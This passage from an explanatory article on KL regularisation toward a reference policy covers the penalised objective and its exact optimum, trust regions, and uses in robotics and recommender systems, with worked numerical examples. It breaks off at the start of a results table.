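# KL regularisation toward a reference policy: why it is used and how it affects learning

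## What does it mean to penalise distance from a reference policy?

KL regularisation toward a reference policy is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The system is trained to maximise its reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from a reference policy, which its designers choose in advance. The size of the penalty is set by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers use the technique in robotics and recommender systems, but its best-known use is in fine-tuning language models. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, train it further on some reward, and penalise it for departing from its original behaviour.

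The penalty is usually used because the starting model has many abilities worth keeping, and because optimising the reward without a constraint can produce text that scores well but makes no sense (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Policies, rewards and decisions

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. Each action affects the room's later temperature, so a good policy has to take later states into account. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current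 state and action, perhaps with some randomness.

A contextual bandit is the simpler case, with one decision per situation. The learner observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and its action does not affect the next situation.

Training a language model can be described as either a contextual bandit or a Markov decision process. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action, which makes chatbot training a contextual bandit with reward r(x, y). Treating each token as an action and the text so far as the state makes it a Markov decision process. For a single reply, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, because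 the text so far and the new token fully determine the next state.

The choice of description matters when something outside the model affects the state. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading the interpreter's output. They used the many-step description because that output enters the state and the model does not control it.

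### The KL divergence, in both directions

For a single prompt x, the KL divergence of π from a reference policy π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. People in the field call it a distance, though Lambert warns that it lacks the formal properties of one. For example, KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) generally differ.

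Language-model training normally penalises the reverse KL, the version with the learner's policy in front. It grows large when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses instead, and it grows large when the new policy rarely or never gives responses that the reference often gives. Suppose a reference gives three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a new policy always gives the third. The reverse KL is log 10, or about 2.3 (all logarithms here are natural). The forward KL is infinite, because the new policy never gives two responses that the reference does give. A policy can therefore drop most of the reference's responses and still incur only a finite reverse-KL penalty.

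Nobody could list every possible response to a prompt in order to compute this sum. The token-by-token structure of a language model makes the quantity manageable. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ_t log[ π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ],

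where y_t is the t-th token and s_t is the prompt together with the tokens before it. If π gives the two tokens of a short response probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and π_ref gives them 0.25 and 0.4, each token contributes log 2. The total is log 4, which is also what one gets from the whole-response probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1.

The KL for a whole response is the KL between the two policies' next-token distributions, summed over the tokens in the response and averaged over responses sampled from π. Small differences add up in long responses, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a thousand tokens. Xiong and colleagues use the same sum over steps for models that call tools. The probabilities of the interpreter's outputs cancel in the ratio, because they are the same whichever policy wrote the code.

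### The penalised objective and its optimum

The learner maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference distribution (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026, a textbook on deep-learning theory). A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Notation varies between papers. In Ji, Zhao and colleagues' *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), η stands for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty, while in the paper by Xiong and colleagues η is β itself.

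Unusually for an objective in reinforcement learning, this one has an exact solution that fits on a line. The derivation takes a few steps of algebra, and Lambert writes them all out. Since the KL term is itself an average under π, both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Now write r as β log exp(r/β) and move it into the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

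This looks like −β times a KL divergence, except that the expression in the denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This π* is a proper distribution. Substituting it gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its value is β log Z(x). With many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately. It requires only that Z(x) be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee.

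The same line proves a fact on which most of the theory rests. The suboptimality of a policy on the penalised objective, meaning how far its value falls short of the best value, is

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in this form, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. The identity turns a question about reward into one about matching a target distribution. It still holds when a neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent π* exactly. Maximising J then means finding the representable policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*). Because KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small error, a slight error in approximating π* lowers J very little, which is why sample complexity is reduced.

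A second derivation, in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), treats the problem as constrained optimisation. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty term, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is therefore the same for every response. The optimal policy raises the probability of a high-reward response, relative to the reference, until the penalty offsets its extra reward.

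Knowing the formula for π* doesn't remove the need for training. The formula gives the relative probability of any two responses, but sampling from π* requires Z(x), a sum over all responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of length 100. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate π* without computing this sum. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, starts from this equation.

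### Three responses

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. Response A ignores the question and has reward 0, B half answers it and has reward 0.5, and C answers it fully and has reward 1. The reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

At β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimum. The table also shows results for a much stronger penalty and a weaker one.

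| | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Response C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Expected reward | | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.30 | 2.18 |

At β = 0.5 the most probable response is B, which has neither the highest reward nor the highest probability under the reference. C has twice B's reward but only a third of B's probability under the reference, and at this β the extra half point of reward multiplies C's probability relative to B's by only 2.72. At β = 0.1 the same half point multiplies it by 148, and C has about 98% of the probability.

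We can check the suboptimality identity on this example. The best value at β = 0.5 is 0.5 · log 2.15, or 0.384. A policy that always gives C earns a reward of 1 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.5 · log 10 = 1.151, so its value is −0.151, which is 0.535 below the best. The formula gives the same shortfall, 0.5 · log(1/0.343) = 0.535. The reference policy has a value of 0.25, only 0.134 below the best, so this objective ranks leaving the policy unchanged above always giving the best answer. If that ranking seems wrong, β = 0.5 is too large for the intended goal. At β = 0.1, always giving C is within about 0.002 of the optimum.

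Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula for π*. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π* as dividing β by ten, so a reported β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change π*, because the constant cancels with Z.

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the optimum approaches the reference. As β shrinks to zero, the optimum concentrates all its probability on the response with the highest reward among those the reference can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference.

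The phrase "among those the reference can produce" excludes some responses regardless of their reward. Suppose a response D has a reward of 1,000 and a reference probability of exactly zero. The formula multiplies exp(1,000/β) by zero, so D's probability stays at zero for every positive β. Ji and colleagues make the same point using the objective, where a policy that puts any positive probability on D has an infinite KL divergence from the reference and therefore a value of minus infinity.

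A language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, so exact zeros are rare in text. Tiny probabilities are common, but unlike zeros, they can rise if the reward is large enough. A response needs 2.3β of extra reward to become ten times as likely relative to the other responses. If D had a reference probability of one in a million, it would need a reward of about 6.8 at β = 0.5 to become as likely as C. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can give a response at most exp(1/β) times its reference probability, a factor of about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

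"Suboptimality" here can mean falling short of either the best penalised value or the best plain reward. In the example, at β = 10, the reference policy's shortfall is 0.006 in penalised value and 0.75 in plain reward. Ji and colleagues remark that under a strong penalty the two objectives differ greatly, and an algorithm that does well on one might not do well on the other.

### Many steps

The results also hold for sequences of decisions, with one adjustment. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the standard formulation. At every step, the learner receives a reward minus β times the KL divergence between its action probabilities and the reference's in the current state. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight, and the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps.

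In place of the immediate reward, the formula for the optimum uses Q*(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of behaving optimally afterwards, future penalties included. The best policy is then

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β ),

where V*(s), the best achievable value from state s, does the work that β log Z did before. The suboptimality of a policy π from a starting state is β times the expected discounted sum of KL(π‖π*) over the states that π visits. The proof is brief. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* shows that β · KL(π‖π*) in any state equals V* there, minus the expected reward net of penalty, minus γ times the expected V* in the next state. In the discounted sum along a path the V* terms cancel in pairs, leaving V* at the start minus everything that π earns.

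Liu also shows that when rewards are between 0 and 1, the reference policy's penalised value is at most H³/(8β) below the best possible, so no learning is necessary if β is large enough.

For text, the step-by-step version can be replaced by treating an entire path as a single action and tilting its probability by exp(total reward/β), as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does for language models. This is exact because the model's own choices determine the whole path. It fails when the environment is itself random, because tilting whole paths by their reward would make lucky outcomes more likely, and no policy can change the odds of a motor slipping. As Liu explains, the tilted distribution then corresponds to altered dynamics and to risk-seeking behaviour. The optimum that a learner can carry out is the step-by-step one above,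 which tilts the choice of action and leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged.

### A uniform reference

The reference can be an untrained policy, such as the uniform policy, which gives each of K actions probability 1/K. KL(π‖π_ref) then equals log K minus the entropy of π, where the entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The penalised objective becomes expected reward plus β times entropy, minus the constant β log K. This is entropy-regularised, or maximum-entropy, reinforcement learning. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) treats it as a special case of KL regularisation. Any result that holds for the KL penalty with an arbitrary reference therefore also applies to entropy regularisation.

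The choice of reference still makes a large difference. With a uniform reference and β = 0.5, the three responses above get probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so C has twice the share it had under the original reference. A uniform reference favours no action over another, so the penalty only encourages variety. That may suit a small set of motor commands, but a policy that picked tokens uniformly would write gibberish. A fine-tuned language model is a better reference for text because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, its probabilities already encode fluency and what a reasonable response looks like.

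### A fixed reference and a moving one

Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence to limit how far a policy moves in each update, which is easy to confuse with the penalty in J. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), improve a policy in small steps. Each step collects data with the current policy and uses them to estimate which changes would help. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the steps must stay small because a policy that changes too much may visit states that were rare in the data, where the estimate is unreliable. TRPO therefore requires that the average of KL(π_old‖π_new) over the states in the data not exceed a small number δ, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it. The old policy comes first here, in the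 opposite order to the penalty in J.

PPO replaces the explicit limit with a clipped objective, so a sampled action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the favourable direction. This only approximates a trust region. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) measured the mean KL divergence between successive policies and found that TRPO kept to its limit almost by construction. Clipping did not guarantee this, and a policy could end up well outside the trust region.

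In both methods the reference is the policy just before the current update, so they limit the size of each update but not the total change over many updates. Consider a robot policy that draws a motor torque from a bell curve of fixed width, and suppose each update shifts the centre by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each update then has a KL divergence of 0.005. After a hundred updates in the same direction, the centre has moved ten standard deviations and the KL divergence from the first policy is 50. That is ten thousand times the divergence of a single update, because KL divergence here grows with the square of the distance the centre has moved.

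Moving the reference undoes the penalty in the three-response example as well. If we solve for the optimum at β = 0.5, make it the new reference and solve again, each round reweights the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds at strength β give the same policy as one round at β/k. The probability of response C rises from 10% to 34%, 66%, 86%, 95% and finally 98% in the fifth round, which matches the β = 0.1 column of the table. Each round's policy is within a KL divergence of 0.30 of the previous one, but the final policy's divergence from the original reference is 2.18. Ackermann and colleagues study a training scheme called reference resets, which moves the reference on purpose.

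The literature does not always distinguish a penalty toward a fixed reference from a trust region. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* calls the penalty toward π_ref the standard trust-region formulation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reference as both a language prior and a trust region. Readers can tell which one a paper uses by checking whether the second argument of the KL term stays the same throughout training.

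Many language-model training runs use both clipping and a penalty toward the starting model, which Lambert calls double regularisation. Clipping can take effect only when the policy has changed since it generated the batch. A run that takes one gradient step per batch therefore never triggers it, and only the penalty can restrain the policy. According to Lambert, DAPO, a training recipe for reasoning models, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, used four PPO update iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, and one for the 405-billion version to keep training stable.

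## Why do robotics researchers keep a learning policy close to a reference?

The KL penalty came into robotics from control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems. Control theorists first adopted it because it turned a hard equation into an easy one. Their reference was the physics of the system when nothing controls it. Later researchers kept the penalty for more practical reasons and used policies learned from data as the reference instead.

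### Control cost as a KL divergence

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) begins with a system's passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probabilities with which it moves from state x to state x′ when nobody controls it. A controller replaces them with probabilities u(x′|x) of its own and pays, at every step,

q(x) + KL(u(·|x)‖p(·|x)),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. This is the penalised objective with the sign reversed. The reward is −q, β is 1, and the passive dynamics are the reference.

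Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the example of a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing it to land tails every time costs log 2, or 0.69, in KL divergence. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38.

In an ordinary decision problem, the value of each state depends on a minimum over actions, so algorithms have to search for it in repeated rounds. With a KL cost, the exact formula for the penalised optimum makes that search unnecessary. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

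u*(x′|x) ∝ p(x′|x) · z(x′), and z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ_x′ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The second equation is linear in z, so a standard linear solver can solve it. Todorov used it to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers. The method ran about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down gave the exact path lengths. In a simulation where a car had to climb a hill and park, the method was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, the two standard methods. Linearity also allows solutions to be reused, because a weighted sum of the z functions for several goals solves a new problem that blends those goals.

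The KL cost also has a physical meaning. Suppose a motor command u pushes a system that also receives random noise of size σ. Over a short time h, the KL divergence between the controlled and passive motion is h‖u‖²/(2σ²), which is the quadratic energy cost that engineers already used. In 2005, Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* had derived a linear equation from this quadratic cost, without writing it as a KL divergence. His method simulates many uncontrolled paths and gives each one a weight that shrinks exponentially with its cost. The best command is the weighted average of the random pushes at the start of the paths.

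Unguided sampling can waste most of the paths. In Kappen's example, a particle had to pass through one of two slits, and 100,000 unguided paths still left errors of up to about 6 in the estimated cost. With 100 paths guided along promising routes, the largest error was around 0.1. Kappen, Gómez and Opper later showed in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) that this sampling method is a special case of KL control.

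Todorov's framework requires that the controls and the noise be able to cause the same changes of state, which excludes disturbances that the motors could never produce. It also penalises control more heavily wherever the noise is small. In *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014) note that the efficient solution is hard to apply to continuous states and actions. They worked around this by compressing a robot's state into a few discrete hidden states. The sampling approach has stayed in use longer. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces it into robot learning and model predictive control, where a controller plans again at every step.

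### Sparse rewards, costly trials and unreliable critics

Recent work in robotics usually takes its reference policy from demonstrations or from other tasks. One reason to keep the learning policy close to this reference is that rewards can be sparse. If a robot hand receives a reward only when a door opens, random finger movements will almost never earn one, and the learner has no successes to learn from. Starting near a reference that already reaches for the handle makes some early successes likely.

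Reinforcement learning can also require too many trials. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that many algorithms need millions of interactions, which rules them out for many tasks that can't be simulated. Some trials are dangerous as well. Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Imitation* navigation robots that misjudge clearances in unfamiliar buildings and hit obstacles.

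A third reason is to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. If all the stored data come from a gripper that closes gently, the critic's estimate for slamming it shut is a guess. A policy trained to choose highly rated actions will favour those whose estimates are too high. The errors also spread, because the critic learns the value of one state partly from its own estimate for the next. A penalty that keeps the policy close to one fitted to the data makes actions unlike those in the data rare. BEAR, an earlier method, addresses the same problem by restricting the policy to actions that the data support. Rudner and colleagues consider this too strict when there are only a few demonstrations, because the robot then has to explore beyond them.

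Researchers could instead train a policy on the demonstrations and then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. Rudner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies trained this way lost what they had learned from the demonstrations.

### References that receive only part of the state

A humanoid that walks to many different places uses much the same gait every time. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) tried to capture this shared behaviour in the reference, which they call a default policy. They trained the reference and the policy together. The policy maximised reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference, while the reference learned to imitate the policy.

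Galashov and colleagues gave the reference less information than the policy, because with the same inputs it could copy the policy and the penalty would vanish. In a typical experiment, the reference received proprioception (the robot's sense of its own joints) but not the goal's location. The best it can do is average the policy's behaviour over all the situations that give it the same inputs.

For example, a robot might walk down a corridor to a junction, with the goal equally often on the left and on the right. In the corridor, the policy always walks forward and the reference learns to do the same, so the penalty is zero. At the junction, the reference gives each turn a probability of one half, so a policy that turns the correct way has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference. The penalty therefore applies only where the policy uses information hidden from the reference. Galashov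 and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, where the KL divergence was low while the robot walked between targets and rose sharply near each target, where it had to stop and turn.

This reference changes throughout training, like the one in a trust region, but it can never match the policy because it lacks some of the information the policy has. In a direct comparison, a penalty toward an older copy of the policy improved on the baseline, but a penalty toward the restricted reference did better.

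Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) extended the idea in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, under the name "behaviour priors". The table shows which references helped most in the two studies, both of which were done entirely in simulation.

| Study | Task | Most helpful reference |
|---|---|---|
| Galashov and colleagues | Humanoid walks to a moving target (sparse reward) | Body information only |
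| Galashov and colleagues | Four-legged robot collects apples in a maze (sparse reward) | Body information only |
| Galashov and colleagues | Four-legged robot moves a box to a target, then walks to another (sparse reward) | Body information and task details such as the box's position |
| Galashov and colleagues | Tasks with dense rewards, or with a simple ball-shaped body | Little or no gain from any |
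| Tirumala and colleagues | Ant-shaped robot moves a box to one target, then walks to another (sparse reward) | Body information and the box's position |
| Tirumala and colleagues | Humanoid or ant-shaped robot walks to targets (sparse reward) | Body information only |

The box task shows how a reference can help. Tirumala and colleagues gave 10 points for moving the box to its target, 10 for reaching the other target and a bonus of 50 for doing both. Most policies learned to walk to the other target but never discovered the reward for moving the box. On their own, the reference with only body information wandered about, while the one that also received the box's position pushed the box around. A policy that stayed close to the second reference repeatedly encountered the box reward it would otherwise have missed.

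A reference learned on earlier tasks can also help with a new one. Galashov and colleagues tested this by training a four-legged robot on the box task. A reference from a walking task helped, one from a simpler box task helped more, and one that also received the box's position helped most. Tirumala and colleagues found that giving the reference a memory can help further. They trained a simulated point mass to visit targets in sequences, some much more common than others. A reference with memory learned which target tended to come next, while one without it visited the targets more or less evenly. Both sped up learning on a new task that used one of the likelier sequences, but the one with memory did so significantly more.

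A reference probably helps less when rewards are dense, because the robot already receives feedback at every step. Galashov and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that a simple body's movement has little structure for a reference to learn. A further experiment, on 30 video-game-like tasks with 648 possible actions, fits their account. Even a reference that received no information about the state improved on a uniform one. It had learned that moving forward is useful about 70% of the time and moving backward about 10%. The gain disappeared when the researchers used a smaller set of actions chosen by hand.

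However, averaging can make the reference favour a bad action. Tirumala and colleagues describe a robot that should steer at −1 or +1 depending on a light that the reference cannot detect. If the reference is a single bell curve, it has to cover both actions, so it centres on 0, which is never a good choice. They also developed references with hidden variables, which can represent several distinct behaviours.

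### A reference that is too sure of itself

Researchers usually turn demonstrations into a reference by training a neural network to output a bell curve, with mean μ_ref and standard deviation σ_ref, for the expert's action in each state. Rudner and colleagues showed that this can make the penalty harmful. Training fits the network to the demonstrated states and leaves its predictions elsewhere unconstrained. The curve should be wide in unfamiliar states to reflect uncertainty, but in a simulated door-opening task its variance fell to nearly zero away from the demonstrations.

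For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = log(σ_ref/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_ref)²)/(2σ_ref²) − 1/2.

The divergence can become very large when σ_ref is small, because σ_ref is squared in the denominator. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.5. The divergence is 1.6 when σ_ref is 0.5, 12.5 when it is 0.1 and about 1,300 when it is 0.01. The gradient contains the term β(a − μ_ref)/σ_ref², which grows just as fast and pulls the policy's action a toward μ_ref. In a state far from the demonstrations, μ_ref may be a poor action, and the penalty then outweighs the reward and keeps the policy close to that action.

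To test this, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean action achieved 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients became very large, and the policy's returns stopped improving or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

None of the obvious fixes solved the problem. Rewarding the reference for higher entropy helped somewhat, but the variance was still high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere. Neither averaging several networks nor using distributions with heavier tails fully prevented the variance from collapsing. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 only kept the KL divergence finite. The researchers explain that the variance has to increase away from the data, or the penalty keeps pulling the policy toward the reference's bad predictions.

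One solution is to use a Gaussian process as the reference policy. This non-parametric model predicts an action by comparing the current state with every demonstrated state, and it is built so that its uncertainty is large when no demonstrated state is similar. The KL penalty therefore keeps the learning policy close to the expert near the demonstrations and lets it explore elsewhere.

Rudner and colleagues tested this reference on three simulated walking tasks, with 15 demonstrations each, and on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 each. On the walking tasks, their method outperformed every method they compared it with, including one that used the same learning algorithm with a neural-network reference. On the hand tasks, it matched or beat the others. It reached a 90% success rate on the door-opening task within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous best method,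 needed four times as many.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the reference's variance. Every reference for the door task used the Gaussian process's mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time by itself. Policies trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100% success, while those trained with variances from neural networks reached at most 20% and eventually got worse. A badly calibrated penalty therefore left the robot performing far worse than the reference.

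The size of the problem depends on the task and the amount of data. On one walking task with all 15 demonstrations, references made from several averaged networks were competitive, though the Gaussian process still scored highest and did equally well with a single demonstration. The Gaussian process is slower, because the computation needed for each evaluation grows with the square of the number of data points. On the same task, a round of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 data points and 47 seconds with 15,000, instead of 12 in both cases. The experiments used compact descriptions of the robot's state, and Rudner and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

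### Robot models that act on images and instructions

Robotics researchers now also fine-tune large pretrained models. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot actions as tokens. They froze the model and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, in simulation. The reward was sparse and based on task progress.

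Researchers compared two ways of adding demonstrations to PPO. One penalises the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), from a frozen model already trained on 2,000 demonstrations. The other, imitation, trains the policy directly to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Both push the policy to cover the demonstrated behaviour, but the KL loss uses observations from the policy's own training and the reference's probability for every action. Imitation uses the states in the dataset, with one correct action for each.

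The table gives success rates in familiar scenes and in scenes with changed images, instructions or actions.

| Training | Online steps | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PPO, starting from the demonstration-trained adapter | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| PPO with imitation data | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 |
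| PPO with forward KL | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The KL loss roughly halved the online training needed. It did only slightly better than imitation data, and most configurations were trained only once or twice, so it is uncertain which method is better. The choice of the forward direction may not matter much, since Galashov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions on a walking task.

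The strength of the penalty mattered more. Poyarkov and colleagues report that success in familiar scenes rose from 0.68 at β = 0.1 to 0.82 at 0.3 and 0.93 at 0.6. Plain PPO, which has no penalty, reached 0.75, so the weakest penalty did worse than none, though this could be chance with so few runs. The researchers also reduced β during training, holding it constant for the first 100,000 steps and then lowering it steadily to zero by step 300,000. Keeping it at 0.6 throughout gave 0.86 in familiar scenes and 0.75 in changed ones, slightly worse than reducing it to zero.

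Sheng and colleagues went further and used no penalty, as some developers of language models also do. They fine-tuned a navigation model that plans a robot's path from camera and depth images. The model proposed 16 paths for each observation, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. In simulated homes new to the model, its success rate rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. They report that removing the KL penalty improved performance in their ablation, probably because the robot had to adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its original training data. They relied on PPO-style clipping and trained only 6.8% of the model's parameters.

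Frozen parameters alone cannot explain why the two studies reached different conclusions, since Poyarkov and colleagues also froze most of their model. The studies differ more in their starting policies. The OpenVLA policy began weaker than its reference, so the penalty could improve it, whereas the navigation policy began as the pretrained model that served as its reference, so the penalty could only keep it near its starting point. The rewards also differed. Sheng and colleagues scored every proposed path for progress, collisions and smoothness, and Galashov and colleagues had found little benefit from a reference when rewards were that dense. The results also conflict less than they first appear, because the best OpenVLA policy trained without a penalty for the last 700,000 of its million steps.

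## What is kept close to what in recommender systems?

A recommender system chooses which films, products or videos to show each user. The user's history is the state and the item shown is the action. Researchers use KL divergence to compare a new policy with the one that collected its training data, the genres in a recommended list with the genres in a user's history, and a fine-tuned model with the model it started from.

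### Staying close to the policy that collected the data

Showing customers untested recommendations can reduce a company's sales, so companies usually train a new policy on the records of an older one, called the logging policy and written μ. These records contain customers' responses only to the items that the logging policy showed them.

Engineers commonly correct for this with importance weights. They estimate the new policy's average reward as

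(1/n) · Σ_i [ π(a_i|x_i) / μ(a_i|x_i) ] · r_i,

where a user with history x_i saw item a_i and gave reward r_i. If the new policy would show an item three times as often as the logging policy did, each recorded response to that item counts three times. The estimate is right on average, provided that the logging policy had some chance of showing every item the new one might show. However, any single estimate can be far off.

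Suppose a service shows film A to 99% of visitors and film B to 1%, and visitors click either film 10% of the time. Every policy then has a true average reward of 0.10. A log of 1,000 visits contains about ten showings of B and one click on it. For a new policy that shows B 90% of the time, the weight on B is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so each click on B adds 0.09 to the estimate. The table assumes A receives its expected 99 clicks.

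| Clicks on B in the log | Chance | Estimate if the new policy shows B 90% of the time | Estimate if it shows B 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.01 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.19 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.28 | 0.104 |

The policy that shows B 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 3.8 from the logging policy, and the other policy has a divergence of 0.004. About a quarter of such logs would contain two or more clicks on B. In those cases, a learner that maximised the estimate would switch to B, although B is no better than A.

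In *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data*, Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues (2024) limit the weights by replacing any logging probability below a threshold ν with ν. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted observation is then at most 1 + √(K/2)/ν, where K is the smaller of the two KL divergences between the policies. They also show that the two policies' average rewards can differ by at most √(K/2). Keeping the KL divergence within 0.02 therefore limits both the possible loss and the possible improvement over the logging policy to 0.1.

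### Training without importance weights

One way to avoid the weights is to maximise the penalised objective with μ as the reference. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, start from the optimum derived earlier, which is proportional to μ · exp(r/β). They train a network to predict the logged items and weight each example by exp(A/β), where A is its reward minus the logging policy's average reward. The examples already come from μ, so the method doesn't need to know μ's probabilities.

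They tested this on 53 million film ratings from the public Netflix Prize competition. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as a reward of 1, ratings of 3 as 0.5, and lower ratings as 0. A small β gives highly rated films far more weight than poorly rated ones. At β = 1,000 the weights are almost equal, so the network just imitates the log.

In the results below, observed reward counts only the cases where the model's top choice was the film the user rated next. Imputed reward uses a separate model to fill in the missing ratings. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that cannot exceed 0.69.

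| Policy | Observed reward | Imputed reward | Distance from logging policy |
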